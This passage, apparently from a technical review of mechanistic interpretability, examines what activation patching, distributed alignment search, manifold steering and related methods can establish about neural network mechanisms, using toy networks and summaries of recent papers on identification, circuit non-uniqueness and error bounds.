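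Both groups accept that the MLP in layer 8 carries little information about name order in ordinary runs, but they disagree about whether a pathway that works only under intervention is an artefact or part of the network's causal structure. Atticus Geiger, one of the inventors of DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) keep the term "illusion" but say the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. They recommend searching in the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

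### Planting pathways to test the detectors

Nobody knows which successful interventions on a real model work through the wrong mechanism. To make this testable, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways that were silent on every test prompt to four language models with up to seven billion parameters. If an intervention succeeded with the pathways switched on but failed with them off, it had used the wrong mechanism.

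An activation's distance from ordinary ones didn't reveal which interventions had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen scored each detector by how often it ranked such an intervention above a genuine success, where 0.5 is chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest ordinary activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46. The misleading interventions were often closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones were, possibly because a hidden pathway lets a small change reverse the answer.

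This casts doubt on some common checks. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long, and concludes that general disruption did not cause its results. That may be right, but similarity to the original activations doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags unusual activations and labels them harmful if they have a large effect on the output. A genuine patch of an important component should also have a large effect, so this rule can't distinguish genuine patches from harmful ones.

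Liu and Chen's own test records the range of each neuron in the later layers during ordinary runs with the same answer, then repeats the intervention with those neurons confined to their ranges. If much of the model's preference disappears, the intervention depended on unusual activity. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of their values was unusual, the scores in the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

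Distributed alignment search (DAS) readily found the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mainly on these pathways, except when the pathway kept every neuron within its range. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of the successes of standard methods relied on neurons outside their ranges. This is only partly reassuring, because the test would have missed almost every pathway that used only unusual combinations. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5-7B, the test did find suspicious cases. On subject–verb agreement, about 30% of the remaining successes relied on neurons outside their ranges. These neurons are active in ordinary runs too, so the interventions may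 have driven a normal mechanism beyond its usual range instead of activating a dormant one. The example network shows how a normal mechanism can produce this result. Adding 2 to h₂ on (3, 1) raises k to 3, and confining k to its ordinary range of 0 to 2 would lower the output from 16 to 12, although k is the neuron that normally performs this computation.

### Steering along the surface of ordinary activations

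Another response is to choose interventions that follow the shape of the ordinary activations. In some models, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass within 0.22 of the centre, which is equally far from every day.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared this straight path with one along the loop. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then set the activation to 50 points along each path. On the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. On the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

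The unnaturalness of the outputs was measured by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and adding up the distance from it along each path. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 for the curved path and 0.93 for the straight one. For people's ages, the totals were 5.21 and 13.49. Across all four tasks, which also included months and letters, the curved path was 2.8 times better on average.

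They also reversed the procedure by searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their ordinary curve. These paths bent like the activation curve, although the match was much weaker for ages than for weekdays. In a model that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, the straight path produced a blurred car that jumped to its destination, while the curved path moved the car smoothly up the hill.

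*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also found that steering along a fitted curve kept a model's predictions closer to the intended distribution than steering in a straight line did. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of capability under strong steering by assuming, without demonstrating, that capability falls as activations move away from the region they normally occupy.

These results support steering along the surface when a researcher wants intermediate values. The choice of path matters less when the researcher only wants to reach the endpoint, because both of Wurgaft and colleagues' paths start and end at the same activations. Steering along the surface also requires a known order of values, which weekdays have but concepts such as refusal or flattery may lack. The comparison covers outputs, not the neurons that produced them, so it doesn't directly test for dormant pathways.

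### What a network can do and what it does

The first premise is that an explanation should describe the network on ordinary inputs. A defender of interventions can reply that do(X = x) is meant to override the normal causes of X. Forcing the barometer's needle low on a high-pressure day also created an otherwise impossible state, yet it correctly showed that the needle doesn't cause storms. If we allowed only combinations of activations that occur in the data, we often couldn't separate the effects of two neurons. The safest intervention would copy the entire state from another input, but that would only reproduce the other input's output.

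This defence works for claims about what a network can do. The weights determine the output for the activations (4, 4) just as they do for (4, 2). An engineer who wants to control a model can use a dormant pathway if it works reliably and has no unwanted effects. Someone checking whether any internal change could make a model produce dangerous text should count such a pathway as a real finding. Liu and Chen also accept that unusual activity may not matter if the claim is only that a direction is sufficient to control behaviour.

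The defence fails for claims about what a network does, such as the claim that GPT-2 uses a particular direction to track name order. To support such a claim, an intervention must act through the parts that produce the answer in ordinary runs. In the copying network, we can test this by holding b at 0, its value on every input. Patching c still changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching the combined direction now leaves it at 1. So the combined direction can't explain why the network normally copies its input, even though patching it can control the output.

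## What a set of interventions can tell apart

In the copying network, patching could not separate neuron c from the combined direction until we also held b at 0. Statisticians call this a problem of identification. We can tell two hypotheses about a network apart only if they predict different results for some intervention that somebody carried out. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

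*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. Suppose we test a circuit by setting every neuron outside it to zero and checking the output on ordinary inputs. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because {A} and {B} are the same size.

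Setting single neurons does tell the circuits apart. When X is 1 and we set A to 0, the network still outputs 1 because B is on, but the circuit {A} predicts 0. Setting B to 0 rules out {B} in the same way, and only {A, B} predicts every result.

### Patching one site at a time

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) studies which hypotheses a patching experiment can tell apart. Suppose patching one attention head raises the logit difference by 0.5. In circuit analyses, researchers often reuse such a number in describing the rest of the mechanism. This assumes that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head had changed.

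Let a be the activation of an earlier component and b that of a later one, with the values a₀ and b₀ in the original run. Suppose the connection between them is linear, so that b = ma + c. There are two ways to patch a single site:

- We patch a and let the network recompute b. The pair of activations then moves along the line b = ma + c.
- We patch b. The earlier activation keeps its original value, so the pair moves along the line a = a₀.

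A hypothesis here is a formula for the output in terms of a and b. If we add a polynomial that is zero on both lines, the new formula fits every single-site result exactly as well as the old one. A polynomial that is zero all along the first line must contain the factor b − ma − c, and one that is zero all along the second must contain a − a₀. Every polynomial that single-site patching misses is therefore a multiple of

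g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first factor is nonzero only if a has changed, and the second only if b differs from the value the network would recompute. An experiment must therefore control both activations at once to detect the term.

In the example network, the connection from h₂ to k is linear when h₂ is at least 1, with k = h₂ − 1. On the input (3, 1), h₂ is 2, k is 1 and the output is 4 + 4k. The table compares this formula with a rival formula that adds the invisible term (h₂ − 2)(k − h₂ + 1).

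| Intervention | h₂ | k | True formula | Rival formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Set h₂ to 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Set k to 3 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Set h₂ to 3 and hold k at 1 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Set both to 3 | 3 | 3 | 16 | 17 |

We can reject the rival here by reading the code, because h₂ reaches the output only through k. Nobody can read off such a formula for two attention heads followed by several layers.

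The last two rows contain combinations that no ordinary input produces, since k always equals h₂ − 1 in this range. The objection about unreachable states therefore applies to the interventions that tell the formulas apart. The difference between the formulas matters to an engineer who plans to edit both neurons, but not to someone who only wants to describe ordinary runs.

### How much single-site patching misses

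A cubic formula in two activations has ten coefficients. The invisible polynomials of degree three or less are the combinations of g, ag and bg, so they fill three of the ten dimensions, or 30%. For n sites with linear connections, patching one site at a time determines only 1 + 3n of the cubic formula's coefficients. With five sites, the formula has 56 coefficients and single-site patching determines 16, which leaves 71.4% of the dimensions invisible. Testing every combination of four values per site would determine all 56 coefficients but would take 4⁵ = 1,024 runs.

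These percentages measure the size of a class of formulas that the analyst chose. They don't give the probability that a real network contains an unnoticed interaction. They also depend on the connection being linear. Kadu and colleagues prove that the simplest invisible polynomial has degree five for the normalisation steps they analyse, and that no invisible polynomial of any degree exists for a simple softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights.

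In a trained model, the recomputed values of b scatter around the line. Kadu and colleagues examined 185 runs on five tasks in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models with eight and nine billion parameters. In each run, they patched a pair of attention layers and summarised each layer's output as one number. Single-site patching could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic formulas in all 185 runs.

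However, the evidence was often weak. Kadu and colleagues estimated g for each run from the activations alone. In 171 of the 185 runs, its average squared size was more than ten times as large when they patched both sites as when they patched one. In 180 runs, this increase was larger than that of 95% of randomly chosen polynomials. A simpler term that ignores the connection, (a − a₀)(b − b₀), increased more than tenfold in 144 runs.

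The tenfold ratio describes how visible the interaction would be if it existed, so it is not evidence that the models contain one. Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs share prompts. When they grouped the runs by model, task and prompt, every run in 28 of the 38 groups exceeded the tenfold ratio.

They also found that a mismatch in the range of values can reverse the comparison between single-site and joint patching. Their single-site patches went beyond the source activation by half the distance between the original and the source, while their first set of joint patches did not. With these mismatched ranges, there were 105 runs in which joint patching seemed to miss some polynomial that single-site patching detected. With matched ranges, there were nine.

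### Does a head's effect carry over?

Kadu and colleagues propose to measure the interaction directly. Let Y(u, v) be the output when we set the earlier site to u and the later one to v. The four-point contrast is

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, b₀) − Y(a₀, v) + Y(a₀, b₀)

The interaction between the two sites is the change in the later site's effect when the earlier site moves from a₀ to u. Single-site patching gives only the last two of its four terms. In the example, where u and v are both 3, the true formula gives 16 − 8 − 16 + 8 = 0, while the rival formula gives 17 − 7 − 16 + 8 = 2.

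The test paired four S-inhibition heads with three name movers in GPT-2 small's circuit for indirect objects. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head changed the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size (root mean square over 256 combinations of values). The largest single change in a run was typically 17.4%.

A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. In all eight templates, the contrast stayed below both limits set in advance, 0.10 logits and 1% of the range of the name mover's effect. The second limit is about 6.5% of the typical effect, because the range was about 6.5 times that effect.

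The test shows that later layers combine the outputs of the name mover and the S-inhibition heads almost by addition. It does not show that the name mover's effect is independent of S-inhibition. S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, and the test excludes this route by forcing the name mover's output.

Kadu and colleagues call the result exploratory. They had planned a comparison with early heads that have no known role in the task, but most of those contrasts were too close to the computer's rounding error to measure. A cubic formula fitted to the single-site data could not have replaced the extra runs, because its typical error in predicting the contrast was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero.

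Larger groups of heads can interact much more strongly. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* describes an experiment on the same task in which heads were ablated by replacing their outputs with their values on a prompt with unrelated names. Ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, a reversal that no measurement on single heads could have predicted.

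### Many circuits and many algorithms

So far, the rival hypotheses have been formulas for the output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted rival circuits and algorithms in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched it in two ways:

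- They ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that got every answer right. For each neuron in such a circuit, they listed the logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each.
- They started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could play the role of each algorithm's variables. They found 159 minimal assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had some.

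When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of assignments from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

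The first count is as high as 85 partly because the test was easy. Each circuit was run alone on ordinary inputs, a test that {A} and {B} both passed above. Setting neurons inside the circuits might eliminate many of the 85. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss because they had already passed tests that intervened on the algorithm's variables.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several reasons not to treat the result as fatal. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer may need an explanation only to predict or control the network's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on one task supports wider conclusions only if the evidence rules out explanations that would succeed there but fail elsewhere. The network with neurons A and B supports their reply, because someone who believed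 the circuit was {A} would predict the network's ordinary outputs perfectly but wrongly expect deleting A to change them.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different circuits for the same task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, which suggests that non-uniqueness is not limited to tiny networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" when two circuits each reproduce the model's performance but share few connections.

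How much this matters depends on whether the circuits implement the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that its circuits do, in which case only the computation's location is uncertain. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not. The two papers studied different sets of circuits, so both can be right, and neither result can be assumed to hold for other circuits.

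Picking the candidate with the highest faithfulness score doesn't reliably identify the best circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares how well circuits of equal size, found by the same search method, behave on held-out tests. In one set, the circuit that did worse on these tests had the higher faithfulness score 24.4% of the time with resampling and 46.2% of the time with mean replacement.

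### Asking researchers to state their assumptions

When experiments leave several hypotheses standing, a researcher can still choose one by assuming that the others are false. Two position papers from 2026 ask for such assumptions to be explicit. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, take their model from economics, where authors who claim a causal effect are expected to say what would have to be true for their data to reveal it. For activation patching, they list three assumptions:

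- The circuit includes every pathway that matters.
- The patch does not activate a dormant pathway.
- The output measure captures the behaviour in question.

Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A high faithfulness score, for example, does not test the second assumption. They want authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and list the assumptions in a numbered section. They also want authors to give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against each core assumption, and to explain how the conclusions would change if that assumption failed.

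Lin and Liu selected ten papers from four areas of interpretability, and one coder examined them. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. None fully tested an assumption, though three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three partly did so.

Two coders then assessed 30 papers. Again, none had a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

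The larger audit adds little to the main finding because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found a section in the body of a paper. One entry in the smaller audit is also questionable. It records no test of assumptions for the paper on the indirect-object circuit, but Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported large gaps. Lin and Liu say their sample can't establish how common the problem is and that their argument doesn't depend on it. That is fair, since a causal claim needs assumptions regardless of how many papers omit them.

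Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them, placing both on Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactual. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supported. A typical case was a patching result described as "the circuit", which suggests there is only one.

A language model made the classifications, and seven models repeated them with moderate agreement (0.56 for the size of the gap). The coding ignored hedges such as "may encode". When claims whose gap came from conventional phrases were excluded, the figure fell to 47.0%. Joshi and colleagues present the figure as a measure of how readers could misunderstand the claims and warn against using it to call the findings unreliable.

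### Putting error bounds on a causal claim

Even a well-chosen set of interventions is usually too large to run in full. Asiaee proposes to define a causal claim as an average and to bound the error of its estimate. The researcher declares a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions and a score s between 0 and 1. The claim is then about

θ = E[s(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I from Π

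A score might measure whether a network and a simpler model agree after matching interventions, or how much of the original answer a patch restores.

The standard bound is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the results look good enough, which makes them more likely to report a lucky streak. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points. The interval is then valid whenever the researcher stops, but after 738 runs its margin is about 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the standard bound.

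A second method gives much narrower intervals when the scores vary little. For each candidate value of θ, it starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against that value as each new score arrives. If the candidate is correct, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The method therefore discards every candidate whose money reaches 20, and the rest form the interval. In Asiaee's experiments, this cut the number of runs needed to confirm a claim by a factor of 10 to 30.

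Researchers may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Asiaee allows this by weighting each score by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the new sampling rule, so that the weighted average still estimates the original θ. In one test, a fixed rule that favoured influential neurons took 131 runs to confirm a claim that ordinary sampling confirmed in 64.

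The choice of Π can decide whether a claim holds. Asiaee removed half of the 512 neurons in one layer of a digit classifier, keeping those that varied most, then swapped some of the remaining activations with those from another image and checked whether the full and reduced networks agreed. The networks agreed 99% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A report of "99% fidelity" therefore means little without the swap probability.

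Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the indirect-object task. The betting method took 102 runs to confirm that the 13-head circuit restored at least 90% of the original logit difference, compared with 1,875 for the simpler method. It took 110 runs to confirm the same for the three-head circuit. The bounds are convincing for the average, but both circuits pass, so the bounds don't show which one is the mechanism. The score also caps recovery at 100%, which hides cases where a circuit overshoots the full model.

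### Comparing the remedies

The three proposals differ in whether and how they can rule out the rival formula for the example network. Setting h₂ to 3 while holding k at 1 gives 8 instead of 7, so one joint intervention refutes the rival. Assuming that h₂ acts only through k rules it out without an experiment, but that result depends on the assumption being correct. Error bounds on single-site interventions can't rule it out, because both formulas predict the same average and more runs would only measure that average more precisely. Asiaee accepts this limit and describes the method as a solution to estimation, not identification.

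Of the three, only joint interventions therefore produce new evidence against a rival explanation, but their number grows too fast to test them all. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit form 325 pairs and about 67 million groups of two or more. A researcher could sample groups from a stated distribution, bound the average error and state what they assume about the groups they did not test. This would be a clear improvement on ranking heads one at a time.

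Testing a sample of head pairs would still miss rare interactions. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong about one of the 325 pairs and right about the others. If the researcher samples pairs evenly, the hypothesis agrees with the network in at least 99.7% of tests and passes a 99% threshold. An engineer who plans to edit that pair should test it directly.
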